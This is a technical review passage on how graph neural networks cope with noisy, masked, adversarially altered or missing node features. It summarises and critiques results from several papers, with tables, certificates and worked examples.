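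Smoothing is also unlikely to be the only reason for GCN's early decline. APPNP uses the same propagation matrix, yet its accuracy on normal nodes held up for ten rounds. The extra weight matrices in a deep GCN, and the difficulty of training them, probably explain part of the difference.

The paper's supplement, *Appendix for Graph Neural Networks with Adaptive Residual*, gives exact accuracies for APPNP on Cora. In these tests, the researchers corrupted randomly chosen test nodes after training. The accuracies are in per cent:

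| Share of noisy nodes | Abnormal nodes, with residual | Abnormal nodes, without | Normal nodes, with residual | Normal nodes, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16.7 | 46.9 | 77.3 | 76.1 |
| 10% | 17.0 | 44.2 | 71.2 | 70.9 |
| 20% | 19.3 | 38.1 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| 30% | 17.8 | 35.4 | 53.0 | 49.7 |

With residual connections, the network classifies abnormal nodes little better than random guessing among seven classes, which would be right 14 per cent of the time. Removing the connections raises accuracy on these nodes to 44.2 per cent when a tenth of all nodes are abnormal. The abnormal nodes' own features contain no information, so the correct predictions must come from their neighbours. On normal nodes, residual connections make almost no difference at that noise level. At the highest noise level they improve accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, which is small compared with the variation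 between runs.

A small residual weight is enough to do this much damage. With a weight of 0.1, an abnormal node always keeps at least a tenth of its error, which here is nearly as long as the ordinary features themselves. (APPNP adds back the output of its first network rather than the raw features, but a much larger input generally gives a much larger output.)

Liu, Ding and colleagues explain their results similarly, arguing that residual connections preserve abnormal features along with the sharp differences that help separate classes. As a remedy, they propose varying the residual weight from node to node.

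Overall accuracy hides most of the difference that residual connections make on abnormal nodes. With a tenth of the nodes noisy, APPNP scored 65.7 per cent over all nodes with residual connections and 68.2 per cent without. That gap is 2.5 points, compared with 27 points on the abnormal nodes alone. Tuning by overall accuracy has the same problem. On Coauthor CS, a network of computer scientists linked by joint papers, the appendix reports that choosing APPNP's residual weight by overall validation accuracy improved the total but neglected the abnormal nodes.

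### Harm to clean nodes

The accuracies on normal nodes also give one of the few direct measurements of how much corruption at some nodes affects others. APPNP scored 84.2 per cent on Cora when every node was clean. On the nodes with intact features, it scored 71.2 per cent when a tenth of the test nodes were noisy and 53.0 per cent when 30 per cent were. A network that ignored the links would have lost no accuracy on these nodes, because the features were corrupted after training.

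The experiment corrupted only 100 nodes, a tenth of Cora's 1,000 test nodes and less than 4 per cent of the graph. Papers in Cora have about four links on average, so the chance that a given paper has a noisy neighbour is at most about 14 per cent. If the damage stopped at direct neighbours, nearly all the papers with a noisy neighbour would have had to change from right to wrong to produce a 13-point loss. It is more likely that the damage reached papers two or more steps away, partly because the errors were so large.

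Errors can spread this far only if the network has enough layers, but they can do so without over-smoothing. The residual connection preserves differences between nodes, yet it barely changed the harm to normal nodes in this test. This suggests that the loss of those differences was not the main source of the harm.

### Noise on every node

Moderate noise on all nodes does far less damage. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, trained networks on clean graphs, fixed their weights and then added independent noise to every feature:

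noisy feature = feature + s × (standard deviation of that feature) × (standard Gaussian draw)

The standard deviation comes from the training data, and the scale s ranges from 0.1 to 2. At s = 2, the noise has four times the variance of the feature. Each node has 768 features, which a language model computes from the node's text.

At s = 2, GAT lost an average of 1.29 percentage points across CiteSeer, PubMed, DBLP (another network of scientific papers) and WikiCS (Wikipedia articles on computer science). On PubMed, GCN still scored 77.4 per cent, GAT 77.2 and GraphSAGE 74.2. Guo and colleagues describe many of the supervised networks as comparatively stable, but some models pretrained on several graphs lost much more.

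Different noise scales could account for much of the apparent conflict with the results for GCORN, the network with orthonormal weights, where noise of scale 1.0 on Cora cut an ordinary GCN's accuracy from 79.2 to 41.7 per cent. If a typical word appears in one of every 80 papers, its feature has a standard deviation of only about 0.11. Noise of scale 0.5 is then 4.5 times the feature's natural spread, and noise of scale 1.0 is nine times. The benchmark by Guo and colleagues stops at twice the natural spread. The two tests also differ in their features and training.

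Smoothing may not be the reason the losses are small. A network that ignores the links can also average out noise, because its class scores combine hundreds of features, and the benchmark does not include such a network for comparison.

### Noise and masking on a dense graph

Such a comparison exists for Amazon Photo, a graph of about 7,500 products with links between those that customers often buy together. Rao, Wa and Athavale (2026), in *Graph Hopfield Networks*, tested noise and feature masking, which sets features to zero, at a level they call 50 per cent corruption. Accuracies are in per cent:

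| Network | Clean | Noise | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 89.7 | 89.7 | 81.2 |
| GAT | 92.2 | 92.2 | 81.4 |
| GraphSAGE | 93.9 | 93.6 | 73.3 |
| APPNP | 92.2 | 91.8 | 65.0 |
| GIN | 92.6 | 92.6 | 91.1 |
| Network without links | 88.5 | 86.6 | 70.7 |
| Graph Hopfield Network, no memory | 94.4 | 94.2 | 86.9 |
| Graph Hopfield Network, grouped memory | 94.2 | 93.9 | 91.9 |

A Graph Hopfield Network alternates smoothing with memory retrieval, which pulls each node's features towards patterns the network learned in training. GIN sums neighbours' features instead of averaging them.

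With noise added, the network without links lost 1.9 points and GCN lost none, so the graph did help, but most of the robustness did not depend on it. The conditions also favoured smoothing, since products in this graph have about 32 links each on average. If all degrees were equal, averaging a node with its 32 neighbours would cut independent noise to about a sixth of its original size. Many of these links were redundant, since GCN lost only 0.6 points when Rao and colleagues removed half of them.

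Masking was much more harmful. This doesn't prove that masking is worse in general, because 50 per cent of one kind of corruption may not be as severe as 50 per cent of another. The pattern across networks is more informative.

APPNP fell below the network without links, although it started almost four points higher. One likely reason is that APPNP scores each node from its own features before it averages the scores over the graph. Averaging reinforces errors that affect most of a class, although it corrects those that affect a minority. Suppose masking independently gives each node of one class a 60 per cent chance of moving to the same wrong class. A majority vote among 33 of these nodes is then wrong about 88 per cent of the time. If the chance were 40 per cent, the vote would be wrong about 12 per cent of the time.

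GIN, which sums neighbours' features rather than averaging them, lost only 1.5 points under masking. Perhaps its sums are large enough to stay well above the network's learned offsets even after masking removes much of the input. Rao and colleagues also think that how a network combines neighbours' features strongly influences its robustness. Since GIN mixes neighbours' features too, its small loss makes it hard to attribute the losses under masking to graph mixing in general.

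The amount of masking also matters greatly. In a separate test of one Graph Hopfield Network, accuracy fell only from 93.6 to 93.2 per cent when the researchers masked 30 per cent of the features. It was 90.6 at 50 per cent and 67.9 at 70 per cent, with wide variation between runs. A test at a single level could therefore make the same network look almost unaffected or badly impaired. The ranking of networks also does not carry over to Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, where all of them lost accuracy at similar rates under masking.

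### Which networks are most sensitive

*A Systematic Study and Analysis of Graph Neural Networks under Noise* (2025) compares four types of network under noise in features, edges and labels. It reports that GAT was the most vulnerable overall and graph contrastive learning was the most resilient. Graph contrastive learning trains a network to give similar representations to altered versions of the same graph.

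GAT lost little accuracy in the test by Guo and colleagues and none under noise on Amazon Photo. Feature noise could still plausibly harm it because its edge weights depend on the features, so an error changes both the values that a node receives and the importance of each neighbour. The overall ranking doesn't contradict these accuracy results because it also includes errors in edges and labels. For the same reason, it is weak evidence that GAT is generally worse than GCN when only the features are wrong.

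The timing of the corruption can also change the comparison. Corrupting features before training can distort the learned weights, but it may also let the network adapt, as with the cut-off on the six-node cycle. A test that corrupts features only after training cannot measure either effect.

### Deliberate changes

A graph network that performs well under random noise may still be vulnerable to an attacker. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* claims that adversarial changes are even more harmful in graph networks than in image classifiers, because local changes spread and grow as nodes exchange information.

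In one experiment, however, clean neighbours gave the attacked node itself some protection, even though the errors were deliberate. Liu, Ding and colleagues chose 40 test nodes in each citation network and used an existing attack method to alter up to 80 of each node's own features. Of the six models they compared, the one that ignored the links was the most vulnerable. The other five were GCN, GAT, GCNII, APPNP and the version with adaptive residual weights.

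This test scored only the attacked nodes, so it did not measure damage to others. In 2020, Finkelshtein and colleagues studied such damage with single-node attacks, in which the attacker alters one node's features to try to change the prediction at another. The attacks worked against several common designs, including GCN.

In the linear version, the effect on the target is the attacker's change multiplied by the walk weight between the two nodes. If the change can be any size, even a tiny weight allows a large effect. The limit on the change is therefore as important as the network, and a result for small changes to word features is weak evidence about features that can take any value.

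Adding layers brings more target nodes within the attacker's range. It can also shrink the targets' class margins faster than it shrinks the attacker's influence on them, as on the six-node cycle. But single-node attacks can also succeed in shallow networks where over-smoothing is slight.

Newer tests use graphs whose nodes contain text. *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (2025) uses ten datasets from four fields and tests models against changes to text, edges or both, made before or after training. It reports that models which withstand changes to text tend to be weaker against changes to edges, and vice versa.

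This trade-off makes sense if models can differ in how much they rely on a node's neighbours rather than its own text, since relying on neighbours helps when the text is wrong but hurts when the links are wrong. The results for graph networks also depended heavily on the text encoder, the model that turns text into features. For the same graph and depth, the same change of wording can produce a small error with one encoder and a large one with another. Models that combine graphs with large language models were especially vulnerable to corrupted training data.

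### Robustness certificates

A robustness certificate proves that no change within a stated limit can alter a prediction, whereas a failed attack shows only that one method didn't find a harmful change.

For a linear GCN with word features, the calculation is exact. Let the margin at node i be the score of the predicted class y minus the score of another class k. Adding or removing word f at node j changes this margin by

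(P^L)_ij × |W_fy − W_fk|

in one direction or the other. If the attacker can change Q words in total, subtract the Q largest drops that are possible. The prediction is safe if the result stays positive for every other class k.

Suppose a paper and its five neighbours all have a margin of 1 before smoothing, and no single word can change a paper's own margin by more than 0.3. If the paper had no links, the guarantee would cover three changed words. After one round of smoothing that gives each of the six papers a weight of one sixth, each changed word lowers the paper's margin by at most 0.05, so the guarantee covers 19 changed words, however the attacker distributes them among the six papers.

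The benefit depends on the neighbours' classes. If there are two classes and two of the five neighbours have a margin of −1, the smoothed margin falls to 1/3 and the guarantee covers six words. With three such neighbours, the margin is zero and there is no guarantee.

ReLUs make the exact calculation much harder, because a change can switch them on or off. In 2019, Zügner and Günnemann introduced a certificate for GCNs that bounds the worst case instead. *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* (2024) says that their certificate covers only changes to features, and that most certificates since have also focused on GCNs. The 2024 method handles attackers who change edges, and tightens its bounds by tracking how much of the attacker's budget each combination of edges would use. A loose bound can leave a safe prediction without a certificate, so the share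 of certified nodes is a lower limit on the share that is safe.

*Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (2023) allows a stronger attacker, who can change every feature of several nodes by any amount. The method makes many random copies of the graph by deleting edges, hiding all the features of some nodes, or both, and then takes the most common prediction across the copies. ("Smoothing" in the title refers to this vote, not to averaging over neighbours.) Corrupted features can affect the vote only in copies where they reach the node being classified.

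If corrupted features reach the target node with probability q, the attack can lower the leading class's share of the votes by at most q and raise another class's share by at most q. The prediction is therefore safe if the lead exceeds 2q. If the method deletes each edge and hides each node with probability 1/2, corrupted features with a single one-step route to the target reach it with probability 1/4, so the lead must exceed 50 percentage points. With a single two-step route, the probability is 1/8 and a lead of more than 25 points is enough.

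A corrupted target node can affect its own prediction without sending a message along any edge. Its features remain visible half the time, so the required lead would exceed 100 points and these settings give no guarantee for it. Certifying such nodes requires hiding features more often, which loses some information. Adding layers also opens more routes, which raises q and makes certificates harder to obtain. The paper suggests intercepting messages from central nodes more often, which would help limit the spread of errors from hubs.

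Certificates usually treat the observed features as exact. *Robustness and Generalization in Uncertainty-Aware Message Passing Neural Networks* (Chernikova, Laber and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption because real measurements are noisy and have limited precision. It starts with a probability distribution for each node's features and calculates how the distribution's moments, such as the mean and variance, change from layer to layer.

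In a linear network with independent errors, the variance is easy to compute from the squared walk weights. Nonlinear functions require an approximation, and Chernikova and colleagues use Taylor expansions and related polynomials. The final distributions give a probabilistic certificate against any further change to the features, provided the length of that change is below a set limit.

Suppose a node's margin is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.3, and an attacker can lower it by at most 0.4. The prediction survives the attack with a probability of about 97.7 per cent. If extra smoothing halved the mean, the standard deviation and the attacker's maximum effect, this probability would stay the same, because all three would shrink in proportion. If it halved only the mean, the probability would fall to about 63 per cent. This kind of certificate therefore reflects both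 how much smoothing protects against noise and how much class signal it removes.

### Comparing the designs

The experiments with random noise and the attack on features answer different questions:

| Test | Corruption | When | Nodes scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Ding and colleagues, noise | All features at up to 30% of test nodes | After training | Abnormal and normal nodes separately |
| Liu, Ding and colleagues, attack | Chosen features at 40 nodes | After training | Attacked nodes |
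| Guo and colleagues | Noise at every node | After training | All test nodes |
| Rao and colleagues | Noise or masking at a 50% level | Not stated | All test nodes |

Only the noise test by Liu, Ding and colleagues measures a node's protection from its own noise separately from the harm that noise does to other nodes. When every node is noisy, a small loss in performance can mean either that both effects are small or that one offsets the other.

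The papers do not report measurements of Dirichlet energy alongside accuracy for any of these tests. Liu, Ding and colleagues use the energy's formula to explain why smoothing corrects abnormal features, and Rao and colleagues include a version of the energy without self-loops in the quantity that their network minimises.

Such a curve would also need careful interpretation. In the Cora example, if every normal paper had 18 words, the abnormal tenth of the nodes would hold about 90 per cent of the squared length of all the features. Most of the initial fall in energy would then come from smoothing the errors and have little connection to the class signal. The network also has only one energy at each depth, so the same fall could accompany higher accuracy on abnormal nodes and lower accuracy on normal ones.

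These experiments include almost no heterophilic graphs. Liu, Ding and colleagues say they do not know how their method performs on such graphs. The four graphs in the main corruption comparison by Guo and colleagues are mostly homophilic. Rao and colleagues tested four heterophilic graphs, but only with clean features.

The two-class model predicts a result for the missing experiment. Suppose a node has nine neighbours and random numbers with mean zero replace its own feature. After one round, its expected average falls from 0.82m to 0.72m if nine tenths of its neighbours share its class. If only one tenth do, the average moves from −0.62m to −0.72m, which is further from zero, because the node's own feature no longer cancels part of its neighbours' signal. A classifier that has learned the reversed rule could therefore still recover the node's class. In an evenly mixed neighbourhood, the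 expected average is zero, so smoothing could not help classify abnormal nodes.

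## Tests with missing features

Anyone using the data can see where values are missing, which is not true of noise or false values. A network can therefore leave missing values out of its averages, or someone can fill them in before training. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Feature Propagation in Learning on Graphs*, Rossi, Kenlay and colleagues (2021) introduced Feature Propagation, which fills in missing values through a form of smoothing, and used it to prepare data for ordinary graph networks.

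### Filling gaps by minimising energy

Feature Propagation starts by setting every missing value to zero. It then smooths all the features, resets the known ones to their true values and repeats these two steps. Forty rounds were enough on every dataset that Rossi and colleagues tried. The smoothing matrix is

Q = D^(-1/2) A D^(-1/2)

Unlike P, it has no self-loops, so a missing node's next value comes entirely from its neighbours.

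The method follows from minimising Dirichlet energy while holding the known values fixed. For a single feature, let x_k be the known values and x_u the missing ones. Q_uk contains the weights that missing nodes give to known ones, and Q_uu the weights among missing nodes. The gradient of the energy ½ x^T(I−Q)x with respect to the missing values is

(I − Q_uu) x_u − Q_uk x_k

A gradient descent step of size 1 replaces x_u with Q_uu x_u + Q_uk x_k, which is exactly one round of smoothing and resetting. The energy is lowest where the gradient is zero:

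x_u = (I − Q_uu)^(-1) Q_uk x_k

Rossi and colleagues prove that on a connected graph the rounds converge to this solution from any starting values. However, the final formula in their theorem uses the wrong block of the matrix and has the wrong sign.

Suppose the end nodes of a three-node path have features 2 and 1, and the middle value, x, is missing. The middle node has two neighbours and each end node has one, so the energy is proportional to

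(2 − x/√2)² + (1 − x/√2)²

This is lowest when x/√2 is 1.5, so Feature Propagation fills in 2.12. That is more than either neighbour's value, because this energy compares features after scaling them by degree. A plain average would give 1.5. (Rossi and colleagues also write the energy as a sum of unscaled differences, which would give 1.5 too, but their algorithm uses the scaled version.)

When two adjacent nodes have missing features, their values take several rounds to settle. On a cycle, where all degrees are equal, suppose the known values on either side of the gap are 3 and 0. The two missing values start at 0 and 0, become 1.5 and 0, then 1.5 and 0.75, then 1.875 and 0.75, and eventually approach 2 and 1, where further rounds would change nothing. Feature Propagation can therefore smooth any number of times without over-smoothing, because the fixed values maintain the differences between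 nodes.

### Accuracy with 99 per cent of features missing

Rossi and colleagues deleted each feature value independently with a given probability, filled the gaps using Feature Propagation and trained a GCN on the result. Average accuracy over seven datasets fell from 79.1 per cent with all features present to 75.8 per cent with 99 per cent of values missing. With the same proportion missing on Cora, two earlier graph networks designed for missing features scored 34.5 and 58.0 per cent, compared with 78.2 per cent for Feature Propagation.

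However, methods that use no features at all came close. Label propagation spreads the known labels along the edges. Positional encodings replace the features with the graph's own low-frequency patterns. The accuracies are in per cent:

| Dataset | GCN, all features | Feature Propagation, 99% missing | Label propagation | Positional encodings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 80.4 | 78.2 | 74.7 | 76.3 |
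| CiteSeer | 67.5 | 65.4 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| PubMed | 77.4 | 74.3 | 73.8 | 73.7 |
| Amazon Photo | 91.7 | 87.7 | 83.5 | 83.5 |
| Amazon Computers | 85.7 | 80.9 | 74.5 | 75.8 |
| OGBN-Arxiv | 72.2 | 69.1 | 67.6 | 65.1 |
| OGBN-Products | 78.7 | 74.9 | 74.4 | out of memory |

On Cora, using all the features scores only about four points higher than using positional encodings, and Feature Propagation keeps roughly half of that gain. The small loss with 99 per cent of features missing therefore mainly reflects how much the links reveal about the classes. The GCNs had only two or three layers, so these tests don't measure whether over-smoothing makes a network less tolerant of missing data.

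Feature Propagation has its clearest advantage when so many features are missing that a node's neighbours are blank too. If whole papers lose their features at random, a paper with four links has a 3 per cent chance of being blank along with all its neighbours when half the papers are affected, and a 59 per cent chance when nine tenths are. Feature Propagation can bring in values from farther away through repeated rounds, whereas a two-layer GCN only uses features from nodes within two steps.

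### Similar features and matching labels

Minimising energy amounts to guessing that a node's missing feature value resembles its neighbours' values, whatever their labels. Two neighbouring air-quality stations usually record similar temperatures even if they fall in different pollution categories, so smoothing can recover a missing temperature. Smoothing can also fail between nodes of the same class, because two papers on the same subject can use quite different words. If two of a paper's four neighbours contain a word and all degrees are equal, Feature Propagation fills in 0.5, although the true value is either 0 or 1.

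That may not matter for classification, because the filled-in value still indicates how common the word is nearby, which can be enough to identify the subject. Rossi and colleagues similarly call correct predictions a more forgiving goal than recovering the features.

Feature Propagation fails when the features that identify the class differ sharply between neighbours. In the six-node cycle with alternating classes and features of 1 and −1, if one + node's feature is deleted, both of its neighbours have −1, so the method fills in −1 instead of the true value, 1. After one round of ordinary smoothing with self-loops, the intact + nodes have −1/3, and so do the two − nodes next to the filled node, which would otherwise have 1/3. The filled node has −1, so a classifier that has learned the reversed rule, in which negative values indicate the + class, still classifies it correctly but misclassifies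 both of its neighbours. If the gap were filled with zero, those two neighbours would have 0, which favours neither class.

Rossi and colleagues tested Feature Propagation on ten synthetic graphs with different levels of homophily, using GraphSAGE because it performs better than GCN when homophily is low. On highly homophilic graphs, accuracy was similar whether 99 per cent of features were missing or none were. The gap widened as homophily fell and was extremely large at zero homophily, where Feature Propagation was only slightly better than replacing missing features with zeros.

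### Why word features make networks look robust

Rossi and colleagues noticed that most methods coped well with up to half the feature values missing, even those that simply replaced missing values with zeros. Ferrini, Lachi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GNNs and Missing Features*, attribute this to the datasets. Zeros already make up 98.7 per cent of the entries in Cora's feature matrix, 99.2 per cent in CiteSeer's and 90.0 per cent in PubMed's, so replacing a deleted entry with zero usually changes nothing. *Why GNNs Look Robust to Missing Features*, a plain-language summary of the research, calls the apparent robustness "partly an artifact of the data representation".

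Ferrini and colleagues support this with a bound on mutual information, which measures how much the features reveal about the labels. For n nodes with d yes-or-no features, deleting each value with probability μ loses at most

n d μ h(s)

where s is the expected share of zeros and h(s) = −s log s − (1−s) log(1−s). The function h is the uncertainty about a single entry. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 bit when half the entries are zero and about 0.1 bits for Cora.

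The proof first bounds the lost label information by all the information the deleted entries could contain. It then adds up the information in each entry as if the entries were independent, which can only raise the total.

This bound is too loose to explain the results. With half of Cora's values missing, it allows a loss of about 70 bits per paper, but a label with seven possible classes holds at most 2.8 bits. Once more than about 2 per cent of values are missing, the bound allows the loss of all the information the features carry about the labels. For seven yes-or-no features that were zero half the time, it would allow a smaller loss, 3.5 bits per node, because there are so few features. Ferrini and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is generally loose and is tight only under strong conditions.

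Redundancy is probably at least as important as sparsity. A Cora paper with 18 listed words keeps about nine when half the entries disappear, and its four neighbours keep about 36 between them. An experiment by Ferrini and colleagues shows the effect of redundancy directly. They used an autoencoder, a network that learns to re-encode data, to turn seven air-quality measurements into 256 numbers. With half of these numbers missing, the F1 score fell only from 0.92 to 0.91. With half of the original measurements missing, a comparable network fell from 0.93 to 0.77. (F1 combines the share of a class's nodes that the network finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are right. It ranges from 0 to 1.)

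### Denser data and less random gaps

To make missing values matter more, Ferrini and colleagues assembled four datasets with few features and few zeros:

- Synthetic has 1,000 nodes with five random features. A fixed two-layer GCN generates the labels, so a graph network can classify the complete data almost perfectly.
- Air has 430 monitoring stations with seven measurements each. The task is to predict the level of fine-particle pollution.
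- Electric has 2,000 points in a model of the Texas power grid, with five features each. The classes are voltage levels.
- Tadpole has 555 patients with 15 clinical and imaging measures. The task is to predict a diagnosis related to Alzheimer's disease.

They also varied why values were missing. A value is missing completely at random if its chance of disappearing doesn't depend on the data at that node, and missing not at random if the chance depends on the hidden value itself. A patient who is less likely to report a high weight creates the latter kind of gap. Ferrini and colleagues used five mechanisms:

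| Mechanism | Which values disappear | Completely at random? |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Every value with equal probability | Yes |
| Structural | All features of randomly chosen nodes | Yes |
| Label-dependent | More values from features that are informative about the labels | Yes |
| Feature-dependent | High values more often than others | No |
| Class-dependent | More of the values that help to identify a node's class | No |

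One simple baseline proposed for this problem is a graph version of the missing-indicator method. It replaces each missing value with zero and gives the network a second set of features, the mask, with a 1 for every missing value and a 0 for every known one.

In a linear network, using the mask as an input is equivalent to learning how to fill in missing values. If a feature has weight w and its mask has weight b, a missing value contributes b to the score, as would a filled-in value of b/w. The network can learn a different fill for each feature and class. Suppose patients who report their body weight average 70 kg and those who don't average 100 kg. Filling with the observed mean would replace every missing value with 70, but with the mask the network can learn a value closer to 100.

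The following F1 scores are for data with half the values missing in both training and testing:

| Dataset | Gaps | Feature Propagation | Zero filling | Mean filling | Missing indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Uniform | 0.882 | 0.856 | 0.867 | not reported |
| Synthetic | Uniform | 0.745 | 0.732 | 0.745 | 0.739 |
| Synthetic | Class-dependent | 0.697 | 0.689 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Air | Uniform | 0.803 | 0.832 | 0.805 | 0.767 |
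| Air | Class-dependent | 0.813 | 0.790 | 0.769 | 0.833 |
| Electric | Uniform | 0.676 | 0.676 | 0.693 | 0.804 |
| Electric | Class-dependent | 0.722 | 0.656 | 0.748 | 0.850 |
| Tadpole | Uniform | 0.809 | 0.797 | 0.830 | 0.814 |
| Tadpole | Class-dependent | 0.804 | 0.819 | 0.799 | 0.828 |

With complete features, the network used with Feature Propagation scored 0.882 on Cora and 0.980 on Synthetic. Removing half the values therefore lowered its score by 0.235 on Synthetic but not at all on Cora. The score on Tadpole also fell very little, so dense features don't guarantee a hard test. On the four denser datasets, Feature Propagation was seldom much better than filling in zeros or means, perhaps because the network averages over neighbours anyway.

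The missing indicator ranked first among these four methods on every dataset with class-dependent gaps, but only on Electric with uniform gaps. This mostly fits Ferrini and colleagues' proof that the mask contains no extra information about the classes when gaps depend on neither the hidden values nor the labels. On Synthetic, adding the mask to Feature Propagation lowered F1 by 0.006 when half the values were missing uniformly, but raised it by 0.051 when 70 per cent were missing in a class-dependent pattern.

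Electric is the exception, and the mask may not be the only reason. With uniform gaps, tuning selected GIN for the missing indicator and GraphSAGE for Feature Propagation. Because GIN sums over neighbours, the mask gives it a rough count of a node's connections. Two of Electric's five features are area and zone codes, which are poorly suited to averaging because the average of zones 3 and 7 is not a meaningful zone. The missing indicator was not the best method in the full comparison, where FairAC, which reconstructs missing features from neighbours using learned weights, scored 0.922 on Electric with half the values missing uniformly.

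The links became more valuable as features disappeared. On Tadpole, with 90 per cent of feature values missing in a class-dependent pattern, a graph network using the missing indicator scored 0.803, compared with 0.435 for a network that used the indicator but no links. Mixing features between nodes can therefore protect well against missing data, at least when the graph is informative.

With 99 per cent of Cora's values missing uniformly, Ferrini and colleagues report an F1 of 0.066 for Feature Propagation, whereas Rossi and colleagues found an accuracy of 78.2 per cent in the original tests. Mean filling also scored 0.066, while zero filling reached 0.655. A classifier that put every paper in Cora's largest class would score about 0.066 if F1 is averaged over the classes, so training probably failed. On PubMed at the same missing rate, Feature Propagation scored 0.793 and zero filling 0.674,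 which agrees much better with the earlier work.

### Different gaps in training and testing

Training records may have selective gaps while newer, automated records are complete. Ferrini and colleagues simulated this by training with half the values missing and then testing on data with fewer gaps or none. When high values were missing more often in training, Feature Propagation scored 0.80 on complete test data from Synthetic. This was only slightly better than its 0.75 on test data with the same gaps as the training data, and far below the 0.98 reached when both training and test data were complete. On Electric, under the same shift, Feature Propagation scored 0.76 and the missing indicator scored 0.92.

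The missing indicator can also fail when the training data has gaps and the test data is complete. After training on Electric with half the values missing uniformly, it scored 0.63 and 0.72 in two sets of runs on complete test data, compared with 0.80 when the test data had the same gaps. Feature Propagation scored 0.76 in both sets. A likely explanation is that the network was trained on few complete records, since with five features only one training node in 32 had no gaps.

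Ferrini and colleagues also tested the mask on large databases where values were missing naturally. It improved results on all four tasks in which 9 to 24 per cent of values were missing. On a nearly complete database, the standard method of filling in missing values with means did slightly better.

### Known gaps and undetected errors

Knowing an error's location makes it possible to stop the error from spreading. In the earlier example, the garbled paper's five neighbours each take on a sixth of its error. If someone marks the record as missing, each neighbour can average its other five values instead. None of the error then spreads, and the only drawback is that the variance of independent noise rises from v/6 to v/5.

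Filling the gap with zero is almost as good if zero lies midway between the classes, because the average and its noise both shrink to five sixths of their size. Zero filling works less well for a quantity such as temperature. If all six stations in a neighbourhood are at 20 degrees and one reading is missing, the average becomes 16.7. The smoothed mask is 1/6, so a network can learn to correct this by adding 20 times the mask. Rossi and colleagues note that a network can learn to ignore zeros in this way but could hardly do the same with random fill-ins, which look like real data.

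Leaving out missing values stops working when almost all of them are missing. With 99 per cent of values missing uniformly, there is only a 5 per cent chance that a paper or any of its four neighbours has a known value for a given word. PaGNN, the earlier network that scored 58.0 per cent on Cora in this setting, passes on only observed features.

Feature Propagation also depends on features being correctly labelled as known or missing. The initial value of a missing feature doesn't affect the final result, so a false value does no harm if it is marked as missing. If it is marked as known, however, the method restores it in every round. When two missing nodes on a cycle lie between a known value with error c and a correct known value, their errors settle at 2c/3 and c/3, and further rounds don't reduce them. Ordinary smoothing on a six-node cycle would eventually reduce the same error to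 c/6 at every node.

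## Tests of depth on clean homophilic and heterophilic graphs

Rossi and colleagues used GCNs with two or three layers in their tests with missing features. Deeper GCNs usually lose accuracy even when every feature is correct, and many researchers attribute this to over-smoothing. If over-smoothing is not the cause, this loss of accuracy is weak evidence about smoothing and even weaker evidence about corrupted features.

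### Accuracy from 2 to 64 layers

Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer (2026), in *Position*, trained GCNs and several modified versions on seven graphs, retuning the settings at every depth. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for the ordinary GCN and for GCNII, which has residual connections. Roman-empire, a graph of words from a Wikipedia article, is the only strongly heterophilic graph.

| Graph | Network | 2 layers | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
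|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 77.1 | 74.3 | 36.0 | 31.9 | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Cora | GCNII | 76.3 | 75.3 | 75.7 | 75.6 | 67.3 | 76.3 |
| CiteSeer | GCN | 75.5 | 74.5 | 73.5 | 58.1 | 53.6 | 18.1 |
| CiteSeer | GCNII | 76.0 | 76.4 | 76.6 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 77.6 |
| PubMed | GCN | 87.7 | 86.1 | 83.0 | 79.3 | 63.2 | 40.5 |
| PubMed | GCNII | 88.3 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 88.5 | 88.2 | 88.6 |
| Amazon Photo | GCN | 86.0 | 73.7 | 48.6 | 29.9 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
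| Amazon Photo | GCNII | 86.9 | 86.5 | 85.5 | 84.5 | 85.0 | 85.1 |
| Roman-empire | GCN | 41.5 | 27.3 | 18.7 | 16.5 | 15.0 | 14.6 |
| Roman-empire | GCNII | 56.9 | 65.1 | 61.0 | 60.3 | 59.0 | 58.0 |

The sudden drop on Cora looks more like failed training than gradual smoothing. From 16 layers on, the GCN scored 31.9 per cent in all ten runs, probably because it put every paper in the same class. At 8 layers, the average of 36.0 and standard deviation of 12.4 are consistent with nine runs at 31.9 per cent and one at about 73. If so, eight rounds of smoothing left enough class signal for good accuracy, but most training runs failed to use it. GCNII's dip at 32 layers is likewise consistent with two failed runs and eight at about 76 per cent.

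The training settings may have contributed. On Cora, Kormann and colleagues fixed the learning rate at 0.001 and set the patience to 30, which normally means training stops after 30 passes without improvement. Training could stop before a deep network that learns slowly at first has learned anything.

Kormann and colleagues describe accuracy and over-smoothing as mostly uncorrelated, but they compare curves and give no correlation coefficients. They measured smoothness mainly with the mean average distance, which compares the directions of nodes' representations, here for nodes up to three steps apart. On Cora at 8 layers and PubMed at 32 and 64, this distance and the GCN's accuracy fell together. On Roman-empire and Amazon Photo, accuracy fell first, so collapsing directions could not have caused the initial loss.

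Their results for PairNorm are also evidence against a simple link between distance and accuracy. PairNorm rescales the representations so that the total distance between pairs of nodes stays fixed. On Cora, the accuracy of a GCN with PairNorm still fell from 69.6 per cent at 2 layers to 38.5 per cent at 64.

### Uninformative neighbourhoods

Each extra layer lets a GCN use features from nodes one step farther away. Kormann and colleagues suspect that accuracy falls with depth because distant nodes carry little information about the label, a problem they call an uninformative receptive field. Their main evidence is that GCNII and gradient gating, another design for deep networks, mostly kept their accuracy at large depths but seldom improved much. If distant nodes held useful information, the deeper versions should have improved more.

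This is good evidence that most of these tasks need only a few rounds of smoothing. The clearest exception is Roman-empire, where GCNII gained 8.2 points between two and four layers. But the evidence doesn't show that distant nodes harm the ordinary GCN, because Kormann and colleagues did not measure how much label information lies at each distance. They call for statistics that would.

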